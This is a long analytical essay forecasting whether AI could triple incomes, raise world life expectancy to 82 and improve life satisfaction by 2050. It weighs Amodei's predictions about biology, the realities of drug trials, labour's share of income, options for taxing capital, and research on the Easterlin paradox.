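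Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario assumes more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They do not say how output divides between consumption and investment, but they do mention foreign finance. The United States can borrow from abroad, but the world as a whole cannot. A worldwide boom would probably either be slower than the scenario or begin with a squeeze on living standards.

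Some of the investment only replaces what wears out. If AI chips last three years, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, an economy with $1 trillion worth of them has to spend about $330 billion a year just to keep the same number running. That spending counts in GDP but doesn't give anyone more to consume.

A forecaster can roughly correct for this. If investment and research rose from 20% of output to 35%, output per person would have to grow 3.7-fold for consumption per person to triple. Even then, the average would not show how consumption is distributed. In the extreme scenario, total income from work is only 0.5% higher than it would be without AI, so nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Similarly, the forecast by James Stock, another economist on the Clark Center's panel, was for national income, which includes company profits. He was less confident that personal income would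 rise.

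## How scientific progress could become longer and healthier lives

To meet the health threshold, world life expectancy has to reach 82 by 2048–2050, four to five years above the baseline. That depends on what medicine can do and who receives it, so faster economic growth alone would not be enough.

### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, who once worked in biology and now heads Anthropic, makes the best-known case for very large gains in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He counts those 5 to 10 years from when AI is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" and companies can run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

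In Amodei's account, AI would do a biologist's whole job, including analysing data, designing experiments and directing the robots or people who run them. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are often new ways to measure or alter cells, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He argues that if AI made them ten times as often, most of medicine would speed up.

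He thinks a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. The same few researchers make them again and again, often with little money, and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so copies of an AI could pursue many at once.

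Amodei accepts that cells grow at their own speed, animal experiments can take months, good data are scarce, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished, so he doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. He thinks human trials take so long largely because the drugs are weak. Showing that a cancer drug adds a few months of life, for example, takes a huge study. Covid vaccines worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months, and he thinks a pace of about one year per drug is achievable.

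His evidence is weaker than it looks. Scientists who make repeated discoveries may have better laboratories as well as more talent. CRISPR worked, but nobody keeps a list of equally clever ideas that failed when tested. The vaccine trials were fast partly because governments paid for factories in advance and because the virus was so widespread that the difference between vaccine and placebo showed within months. Trials of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would have neither advantage.

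### What slows biology down

The science writer Niko McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, replies that slow experiments and poor data would prevent such an AI from reaching its potential. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Biologists can't predict whether a plant gene will work in the bacterium *E. coli*, so they have to try it. He quotes the researcher Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory needed six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had spoiled a project.

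McCarty and Amodei list mostly the same obstacles and disagree mainly about the order in which they will be overcome. Amodei expects AI to invent faster methods, while McCarty thinks biologists need faster methods first, to collect the data that a more capable AI could learn from.

Another objection concerns the choice of target, the molecule in the body that a drug is meant to act on. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* reports an argument by Daphne Koller, founder of the drug developer Insitro, that AI is getting better at making drugs that fit their targets, but most drugs that fail in trials already fit theirs and fail because the target was the wrong one.

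Better research tools have fallen short of expectations before. OpenAI notes in a paper on biomedical research that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, while DNA sequencing has improved a billionfold. Part of the decline is because each new drug has to compete with all the good ones already on sale. But the decline is still a strong reason not to assume that making the first step of drug research much faster will produce many more medicines.

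Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. One of them, in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that he gives no reason for AI to stop near the level of the best humans. Amodei answers in a footnote that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns once other factors become the limit. That answer is fairly strong for a forecast with a date, because a smarter AI would waste fewer experiments but a trial that follows patients for a year would still take a year.

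### From a target to a falling death rate

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows the steps a drug has to go through. The disease scars the lungs, and patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used one AI system to rank proteins that might drive the scarring and picked one called TNIK. A second system designed a molecule to block it. The drug then went through laboratory tests, a small safety study in people and a 12-week trial in 71 patients. In September 2026 doctors gave the first dose in the large final trial, which will treat about 320 people for a year each. Its main results are due in October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Approval, manufacture and delivery would come after that.

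The table's typical figures for human trials come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as quoted by AIAIAI.FYI, and those for early discovery come from Insilico.

| Step | Usual time | Share of drugs that move on | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design a drug | 2.5 to 4 years | varies | Insilico reports 12 to 18 months |
| Test it in cells and animals | months or longer | varies | Fewer wasted experiments; cells and animals grow no faster |
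| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | several months | about 70% | Safer molecules |
| Phase 2: signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | several months to 2 years | about 33% | Better targets, so fewer failures |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Faster recruitment; the same wait for results |
| Regulator's review | about half a year on the fast track | most | Faster paperwork |
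| Manufacture and delivery | years | varies | Better planning; clinics still need staff and money |

Multiplying the three trial rates gives an overall success rate of 6% to 7%. Other estimates find that 8% or 12% of drugs entering human trials win approval, depending on which drugs they count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a recurring gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can feasibly test. Insilico's faster design saves one to three years, but most of the development time and nearly all of the failures come after design.

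Reducing failures would therefore help more than designing molecules faster. If each drug for a disease has an 8% chance of approval, researchers need to test 28 to have about a 90% chance of at least one success. At 12%, they need only 18. This assumes that the drugs fail independently, but they often don't, because drugs aimed at the same wrong target all fail together. According to Hindustan Times, the investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 programmes aimed at each of the eight most popular targets, and he expects AI to make the crowding worse.

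Some companies simulate drug trials to try to predict which will fail. One company, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several high-profile trials before the results were known, and five of the first six were right, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. The wrong prediction was that a heart drug would succeed. This record is promising but limited, since someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time. US regulators also announced measures this autumn to speed up trials, which could create a way to use such predictions.

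### The last useful date for a discovery

Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, expects AI to cut average development time from 12 years to about 8 within a decade. Since the threshold uses the average for 2048 to 2050, a treatment has to be in wide use by the start of 2048 to have its full effect on that average. The table counts back from that date, with development time measured from the choice of a target to approval. The last row allows a year for design and a year for trials, which is close to Amodei's best case.

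| Development time | Latest start if the drug takes 5 years to spread | Latest start if it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years (today) | 2031 | 2026 |
| 8 years (Narasimhan) | 2035 | 2030 |
| 2 years (close to Amodei) | 2041 | 2036 |

Five years is a reasonable guess for how long a pill would take to come into wide use in countries with good health systems, but even ten may be too short for the whole world. Combination drugs for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996 but took about twenty years to reach half the people living with the virus worldwide.

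Health gains by 2050 therefore depend heavily on when advanced AI arrives. If machines match human researchers only in 2042, the median date in the latest AI Impacts survey, their new drugs will come too late to have their full effect by 2050, even if development takes only two years. If they do around 2030, researchers will have a few years to find treatments under Narasimhan's assumption and about a decade under Amodei's. A drug approved in 2047 would save some patients before the end of 2050, but too few to change the world average much.

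### What AI-discovered drugs have achieved

By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, which expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. In two large trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo. In a comparison with an older, approved pill of the same type, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% on the older pill, according to HealthDay's *EADV* (2026).

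People dispute how much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with simulations of how molecules interact. Its head of research said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound that Nimbus identified in 2020. Ramy Farid, whose company Schrödinger supplied the technology, thinks few people heard about the work because "we weren't calling it AI". Either way, zasocitinib shows that computers can help design a better drug for an already known target. The drug treats psoriasis, which kills few people, and the FDA's decision came more than six years after Nimbus identified the compound.

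Rentosertib is a better test of Amodei's argument because AI chose both the target and the molecule. In the 71-patient trial, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. Side effects were about equally common in all groups, including placebo, as AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports. But the trial was mainly a safety check, and each of its four groups had only about 18 patients. Many drugs have looked this good in a small trial and failed in a larger one. A clear success for rentosertib in 2029 would be much stronger evidence for Amodei's argument than an approval for zasocitinib in 2027.

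Success rates for the whole field are also uncertain. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, well above the industry average, and 40% passed phase 2, which is about average. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a 45% phase 2 success rate for AI-focused companies, against 29% for the industry. The sources differ mainly in their figures for the industry, since their phase 2 rates for AI drugs are close. If 85% of AI drugs passed phase 1 and 40% passed phase 2, and they did no better than others in phase 3, about 9% would succeed instead of 6% or 7%, which is a useful gain but far from a tenfold speed-up.

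All these rates come from very few drugs. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, of which only eight had completed phase 2. One more failure among those eight would lower the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, would benefit from claiming an advantage, but he told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate. At the same event, the chemist Michael Levitt attributed this partly to researchers having good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

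AI is also starting to search for drug targets on a much larger scale. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* describes a system at Stanford University in which thousands of AI agents catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week. Drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market when their target was concentrated in one type of cell and its gene worked like an on-off switch than when their target was broader. This pattern comes from past data, and choosing targets by it may not raise success rates by as much.

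The Stanford system then proposed a lung cancer treatment aimed at a protein called B7-H3, using only information from before 2025. A drugmaker pursued the same approach later in 2025, which the researchers count as independent support. The support is weak, because companies had already been testing drugs of this kind against B7-H3 in patients for several years, so the system could have found the idea in existing information. The Stanford team now plans to test other proposed targets in the laboratory.

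Forecasters expect AI-discovered drugs to make up a steadily growing share of new drug sales. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public to forecast that share for recently approved US drugs.

| Group | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | similar to experts | similar to experts | 45% |
| Public | similar to experts | similar to experts | 15% |

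Superforecasters are rarely more optimistic about AI than the experts, but here they also saw a 25% chance that the share would exceed 70% in 2040. The question's wording allows such high figures. Many forecasters who gave them counted any drug that machine learning had helped to find, which could include nearly all drugs by 2040. The forecasts for the next few years may depend mostly on whether zasocitinib counts. Sales are also a poor guide to health, because a profitable psoriasis pill raises the share far more than a cheap malaria vaccine does. The drug industry's own plans look modest. Survey data in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) suggest that the number of new development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years.

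### Why cures add so few years

Curing a deadly disease adds less to life expectancy than most people expect, because those it would have killed soon face other diseases. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years of age, a pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. If a treatment prevents a share *p* of deaths at every adult age, people of each age face the risk that slightly younger people faced before. Life expectancy then rises by roughly

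years gained = 8 × log₂[1 / (1 − *p*)]

| Share of adult deaths prevented | Years gained |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 |
| 20% (about cancer's share in the United States) | 2.6 |
| 33% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 27 |

By this formula, a complete cure for cancer would add under three years to life expectancy in a rich country. The true figure is slightly higher because cancer kills more people in middle age than the formula assumes. If the gains came only from adults, beating the world baseline by four to five years would require preventing about a third of adult deaths.

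Amodei's boldest prediction is that lifespans could double to 150 within a decade or so of powerful AI. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. Much of that increase came from fewer children dying, as he acknowledges, and countries where few children now die can't repeat it. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 by curing diseases alone would require cutting death rates at every age by a factor of more than 400.

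Demographers who study long-lived populations are sceptical of radical life extension. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, Olshansky and colleagues (2024) examined the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States. They found that life expectancy has risen more slowly since 1990, and concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can markedly slow ageing. However, in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) showed that life expectancy in whichever country had the highest had risen by about two and a half years per decade for 160 years, repeatedly passing limits that experts had proposed.

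### What slowing ageing would add

Slowing ageing would delay cancer, heart disease and dementia together, whereas preventing only one of them leaves people to develop the others. *Substantial Health and Economic Returns From Delayed Aging* (Goldman et al., 2013) estimates, from a simulation of older Americans' health, that a modest delay in ageing would add 2.2 years of life, most of them healthy. Amodei notes that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, but nobody has shown that any drug slows ageing in people.

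The benefits would also build up slowly. Suppose a drug slows ageing by 20% and every adult in the world starts taking it in 2040. By 2050 their bodies will have aged eight years instead of ten, so they will face the death rates of people two years younger, and life expectancy will be about two years higher. A 30-year-old who took the drug for life might gain nine years, but nearly all of that would come after 2050. Only a treatment that reversed ageing could do much more by 2050.

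Proving that a drug extends life is also hard, because a trial that waits for healthy volunteers to die would last decades. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing that would let researchers tell within a few years whether a drug works. He concedes that scientists could double the human lifespan and be unable to confirm it in that time.

### Existing treatments in poor countries

Existing medicines could add more years to life expectancy in poor countries than a cure for cancer would in rich ones. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 70 of every 1,000 children die before age five. Cutting that to 12, the threshold set for the world, would save 58 children per 1,000. If each lived another 65 years, life expectancy would rise by nearly four years (58 × 65 / 1,000).

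AI could help here without discovering anything, for example by planning vaccination campaigns or guiding nurses where there are no doctors. It could also find treatments that are easier to deliver, such as a malaria vaccine that needs only one dose. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He argues that people generally get to use new medicines once they exist. That holds better for rich countries than for poor ones. Many of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists blamed persisting deaths on weak health systems and poverty, and in poor countries these would also hold back new drugs. Faster progress in biology could also lead to deaths if someone used it to engineer a pathogen, which a later section covers.

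If global life expectancy matched Europe's current 79.6 years, it would be almost six years higher than today, without any new medicine. That would be about 70% of the rise needed to reach 82. Europeans live longer partly because of better medicine, but also because they have cleaner water, safer roads and more money. A complete cure for cancer would add slightly more than the remaining 2.4 years, and ordinary progress in rich countries would probably add some of those years by 2050.

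## Whether gains reach most people and make their lives better

Faster growth and better medicine count towards a flourishing outcome only if they reach people who own little. Most of these people live on what they earn from work, whether for an employer, at a market stall or on a small farm, so who gains depends first on how AI affects those earnings.

### How income can triple while pay stalls

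Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In the United States it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures quoted in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). Average pay depends on this share and on output:

growth factor of average pay = growth factor of output per worker × (new labour share / old labour share)

The fall in labour's share of income in the United States left average pay 14% lower than it would have been had the share stayed constant, so pay rose less than output did. If output per worker tripled and labour's share fell by the same proportion again, average pay would still rise to about 2.6 times its current level.

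*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes the two forces behind this formula. The productivity effect is the rise in output per worker, which makes firms want more labour. The displacement effect is the fall in labour's share as machines take over tasks. As long as AI needs people to work alongside it, the productivity effect is larger, so pay rises even as labour's share falls. If AI can replace workers completely, the displacement effect is larger, and pay falls even though output per worker keeps rising.

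*Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would raise average American wages, assuming competitive markets. The estimate doesn't cover median wages. Some automation adds little output. Self-checkout tills, for example, replace cashiers mainly by shifting their work to customers.

Complete automation would be far worse for people who live on wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell argues that capital and labour have so far needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so hands become more valuable as hammers become plentiful. This has kept capital's share of income between 20% and 40% in rich countries. Robots that need no human hands would remove that limit, and capital's share would approach 100%. Trammell thinks the Gini index for income could then settle at about 95,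 even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record is 63, in South Africa in 2014.

The essay gives no date for this, and Trammell accepts that labour's share could rise if some important work still needs people. So a forecaster who doubts that machines will do nearly everything by 2050 should expect something closer to the 2.6-fold rise than to a collapse in pay.

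A hypothetical economy of 100 households illustrates the bad case. All the households earn the same wage, but ten own all the capital. Average income triples while labour's share of total income falls from 60% to 21%.

| Income per household | Before | After | After, with 49% of capital income shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Each of the 90 households without capital | 60 | 63 | 180 |
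| Each of the ten owners | 460 | 2,433 | 1,380 |

The median household's income rises 5% in an economy that has tripled. Sharing about half of the capital income would triple every household's income, including that of the households that own the capital.

Real ownership is less extreme than this, but still very unequal. According to Trammell, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips or robots. Fast-growing AI companies also stay private for longer, which keeps small savers from investing in them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

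### How people without capital could gain

Lower prices can spread the gains from AI without new policy. In response to a Financial Times survey reported by udn, the economist Tim Leunig called them the main way new technology spreads its benefits and said they help everyone by definition. But they help some people more than others, depending on what becomes cheaper. If a family spent 60% of its income on food and housing and AI made everything else free, its income would buy only 1.67 times as much as before, far short of a tripling.

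Taxes and transfers could do more, but most governments tax wages heavily, and wages would be shrinking as a share of income. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend relying first on consumption taxes. A consumption tax at a constant rate is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a tax on existing wealth, so it reaches the owners of capital without discouraging new investment. If the government pays out the revenue in equal amounts to everyone, even a flat tax redistributes from rich to poor.

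The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens (the small units of text that AI systems process) or robot services only when consumers buy them. Taxing computing power or robots at this stage would slow the investment that makes everyone richer. Those taxes would make sense later, if AI systems produced most of the economy's value and used much of it for purposes other than human consumption. In their simple model, the best yearly tax on AI capital would then equal the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

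Trammell prefers a progressive tax on capital itself, along with heavier taxes on large inheritances. He argues that a flat consumption tax would not stop the ownership of capital from concentrating, and that the rich could delay spending until a later government lowered the rate. He concedes that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, because growth would come mainly from accumulating capital.

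Higher returns would also let owners move their capital abroad more quickly. An investor might have equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she reinvests all her returns in the other country, she will have twice as much there as in the taxed country after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. Trammell therefore thinks the tax would need worldwide coordination, which he considers possible but unlikely.

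Consumption taxes may not redistribute enough to meet the income threshold by 2050 if owners reinvest much of their income. In the invented economy, if owners reinvest two-thirds of their capital income, total consumption is only 142 per household. Even divided equally, that would fall short of the 180 needed to triple the typical household's 60.

The transfers would also have to be very large. Sharing 49% of capital income in the example would take 39% of national income, while the average OECD country collects about 34% of GDP in total taxes and many poor countries collect around 15%. But Trammell thinks voters may accept higher taxes once large rewards are no longer needed to make people work hard. That depends on voters still deciding tax policy, which the next section considers.

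Public ownership would avoid some of these problems if it began early. Korinek and Lockwood list three versions: sovereign wealth funds that buy shares in AI companies, windfall clauses in which companies promise to share exceptional profits, and "Universal Basic Capital", which gives everyone a stake. Paying people from a public fund is practical, since Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The difficulty is making the fund large enough. A fund that owned 5% of the capital in the invented economy would add 12 to the typical household's 63.

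Governments could also provide public services instead of cash. Free diagnosis or tutoring would not count towards the consumption threshold, but it could save children's lives and might raise people's ratings of their own lives.

### Why poorer countries might gain less, or more

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers more productive. Trammell expects this advantage to disappear if machines no longer need workers. A narrower version of this worry among the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists is that robots will take factory jobs back to rich countries. Oil and minerals could not make up for the loss, since natural resources earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

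A flourishing outcome could still happen if poor countries stopped catching up with rich ones, because the thresholds require poor people to reach certain levels, whatever the gap with the rich. If every country grew at the same rapid rate, a poor country's income would triple when the world's did. The greater danger is that the poorest countries grow more slowly than the rest of the world, as many of them already have.

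Limited computing capacity could slow the spread of AI's gains to poor countries. In 2025, Oxford University researchers counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. Poor countries can rent capacity abroad, but they have to pay in foreign currency and depend on another country's export rules. Weak clinics and unreliable electricity are harder to work around than a lack of data centres.

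Most economists in the Financial Times survey were optimistic about countries that adopt AI without developing it. Of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe, 54% thought AI would significantly raise growth and productivity in many or nearly all G20 members over the next ten years. Jumana Saleheen of the investment firm Vanguard called the adopting countries a second group of winners that will benefit later. However, the survey is weak evidence about the poorest fifth of humanity, because most of the poorest countries are not G20 members in their own right. The International Monetary Fund's October outlook also tied countries' prospects to how ready they are to absorb the technology.

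Cheap expertise could help poor countries more than rich ones, because they have fewer doctors and teachers. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, published in 2025, secondary-school pupils used an AI tutor after school for six weeks, with teachers guiding them. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with pupils outside the programme, a large gain for such a short time. The comparison pupils did not get the extra teaching hours, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the AI.

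OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI assistant that checked clinicians' decisions during nearly 40,000 patient visits. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. The study did not show a clear improvement in how patients felt afterwards. In another Kenyan trial, Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser and found no gain on average. The stronger businesses improved by about 15%, while the weaker ones did about 8% worse, apparently because their owners asked about harder problems and followed poor advice.

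These trials give more reason to hope for better services than for higher incomes among the poorest people. A nurse who makes fewer mistakes helps any patient who comes to the clinic, but an AI adviser that helps the best businesses most could widen the income gap within a poor country.

### Does growth make people more satisfied?

Even if incomes rose for nearly everyone, people might not rate their lives any higher. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that a country's average happiness need not rise as it grows richer. O'Connor, who worked with Easterlin, defends the modern version in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2026), which holds that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but that over the long run faster economic growth is not associated with faster gains in happiness.

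The main explanation for why economic growth may not make people happier is that they compare themselves with others. A woman who gets a rise when her colleagues don't feels better off than them, but if everybody gets one, her relative position is unchanged. People also get used to what they have, and growth can bring pollution, congestion or weaker communities that offset its benefits.

O'Connor's examples include poor countries, where extra money should matter most. India's average life satisfaction stagnated during years of strong growth, and Brazil's rose only modestly while its income per person more than doubled. In China, rising unemployment and cuts to the welfare state appear to have cancelled a possible gain in satisfaction. O'Connor cites studies finding that growth is more likely to raise satisfaction when inequality is not rising and people's social ties stay strong.

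Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers dispute the facts behind the paradox. In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), they found that satisfaction rises with income across countries, and they found no income level at which it stops rising. In *The New Stylized Facts about Income and Subjective Well-Being* (2012), Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers point out that the survey questions had changed in Japan, a favourite example of growth without greater happiness. In 1964 the top answer changed from being generally satisfied to "completely satisfied", and the share choosing it fell from 18.3% to 4.4%. When the wording stayed the same, satisfaction rose. It also rose with income in eight of the nine European countries with long records.

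The United States remains an exception. Income per person has about doubled there since 1972, while happiness has fallen slightly. Sacks and colleagues suspect that inequality is the reason. The log of average income rose by 0.8, but the average of log incomes among the people surveyed, which should matter more for satisfaction, rose by only 0.17.

O'Connor replies that many apparent successes are recoveries from a recession or from the collapse of communism, and that only trends longer than a business cycle count. This rule is fair, but it leaves few independent observations per country, so a real but moderate effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

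The third well-known study measures daily feelings instead of overall satisfaction. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that happiness levels off above about $75,000 a year, and Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it doesn't. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being*. More than 33,000 employed Americans had answered the question "How do you feel right now?" on their phones, 1.7 million times in all. Among the least happy 15% to 20%, happiness stopped rising at around $100,000. It kept rising with income for the rest, and rose even faster for the happiest.

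Both sides had been partly right. Kahneman and Deaton's yes-or-no questions measured misery well but did not distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. As Killingsworth told Knowledge at Wharton, "if you're rich and miserable, more money won't help". The effect of income on happiness was small for everyone. Median happiness was only about five points out of 100 higher at $250,000 than at $15,000, or about two points for each tripling of income. The study compares different people at one time, so it can't show what happens when a whole country gets richer.

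### What a tripling would do to the ladder

Researchers usually measure income in logarithms because each doubling seems to add about the same amount of satisfaction. The slope is the number of satisfaction points associated with one unit of log income. Tripling income adds ln 3, or about 1.10 units, so the expected rise in satisfaction is about 1.10 times the slope.

Sacks and colleagues found a slope of 0.34 standard deviations across 122 countries, using the Cantril ladder. (Their text once describes this as the gain from a doubling, but the figure fits a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm better.) If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, the slope is about 0.75 points. In *Economic development and emotional well-being*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026) followed 33 European countries from 2006 to 2023 and found a slope of 1.26 within countries over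 time, using a similar 0-to-10 life satisfaction question.

O'Connor's figures are less gloomy than they sound. The largest estimate in the research with Easterlin is that one extra percentage point of growth would take about 100 years to raise happiness by one point. A century of extra growth at 1% multiplies income by about 2.7, which is one unit of log income, so happiness rises by about one point per unit. That is a steeper slope than Sacks and colleagues found on the ladder. Rapid growth would produce the same gain in decades.

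| Source of the slope | Slope | Rise if everyone's income triples | World score, starting from 5.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict form of the Easterlin paradox | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Sacks and colleagues, across countries | about 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Largest estimate that O'Connor reports | about 1 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, within Europe | 1.26 | 1.4 | 6.8 |

A slope of 0.51 would be enough to reach the threshold of 6.0, but the true slope may well be lower. The estimated slopes are associations, and countries that grew rich also tended to build welfare states and hospitals, which could account for part of the slope. *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction* (Proto and Rustichini, 2013) found that satisfaction flattens once income per person passes about $15,000. Recent data also suggest a lower slope. World income per person grew by roughly 20%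 over the past decade, which should have raised the ladder score by 0.15 at a slope of 0.75, yet the score barely moved. The pandemic could have hidden a rise of that size, but not a much larger one.

A slope of about 0.5 is a reasonable central guess, which makes reaching 6.0 about as likely as not if everyone's income triples. The institute's panel expects much less, partly because few of its members expect a tripling. How the gains are distributed matters just as much. In the invented economy where the median household gained 5%, the average of log incomes rises by only 0.21, so even a slope of 0.75 gives a rise of only 0.16 points. If the capital income is shared, the rise is 0.8 points.

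### Life without necessary work

All of these slopes come from a world where most adults have to work. If AI removed that need, people would gain time but might lose status, company and a reason to get up. Studies of unemployment consistently find that it lowers life satisfaction by more than the lost income explains. In the 1930s, after the textile factory closed in the Austrian village of Marienthal, researchers found that men with nothing to do walked more slowly and borrowed fewer library books.

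Some of the harm of unemployment seems to come from violating the social expectation that people work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) followed long-term unemployed Germans who reached retirement age. Their days and incomes hardly changed, but they became more satisfied with their lives once they could call themselves retired. Unemployment might therefore hurt less if nobody were expected to work. It is also encouraging that large lottery prizes in Sweden raised winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade, though most winners kept working.

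Cash-transfer trials come closest to testing income without work. OpenResearch, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped fund, ran one of the largest in the United States. It recruited 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. A random third received $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and the others received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

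Recipients worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group and spent much of the extra time on leisure. They felt less stressed and had less trouble affording food in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second. The researchers found no clear improvement in physical health. A 40% rise is only 0.34 units on the log scale, so a small lasting effect would not be surprising, but the fading is still some evidence that people adapt.

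Cash has done more for people who started with much less. In western Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households in randomly chosen villages. Walker and colleagues (2025) found that deaths before age five fell by nearly half among families who received the money. This seems to be largely because mothers could reach a clinic and rest around the birth. An earlier Kenyan trial by Haushofer and Shapiro (2016) found that smaller grants raised life satisfaction by about 0.17 standard deviations within months.

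None of these trials can show what happens when nobody's work is needed. Recipients lived among people with jobs, knew the money would end, and mostly kept working.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case, in which technology makes all human effort practically unnecessary, not just paid work. A pill could keep people fit without exercise, and parents might wonder why they should read to their child if a machine does it better. Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People would have pleasure and rich experiences, and could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to use clubs to get the ball into the hole. Some natural purposes would remain too, because a friend may want a visit from you in particular, and a tradition may require people to carry it on themselves.

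Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) gives critics an answer, though it came well before Bostrom's book. Wolf argues that a meaningful life requires loving something worth loving, so a person who happily spends her life on crossword puzzles may be fulfilled without her life being meaningful. Invented goals seem much like those puzzles. Wolf's objection is strong against games but weaker against friendship and tradition, which are worth caring about even if a machine could do the practical tasks involved better.

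Bostrom's problem will probably not determine the outcome for 2050, because reaching the world he describes requires far more than tripled incomes. By then, people could instead face the older problem of losing their jobs in a society that still respects work.

### If the ladder stays flat

A world could meet every threshold for health, income and poverty and still score 5.5 on the ladder. It would reach level 2 under the definition used here but would not count as a flourishing outcome. Some people will find this absurd, because parents whose children survive have gained something enormous, however they rate their lives ten years later.

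The measure may also be at fault, since people may raise the top rung as the world improves. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, try to correct for this with surveys that ask people to rate both their present and their past lives. Suppose a woman rated her life a 6 ten years ago and rates it a 6 today. If she now rates her life back then a 4, her scale has probably moved. After this correction, they find that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, as much as GDP and health did.

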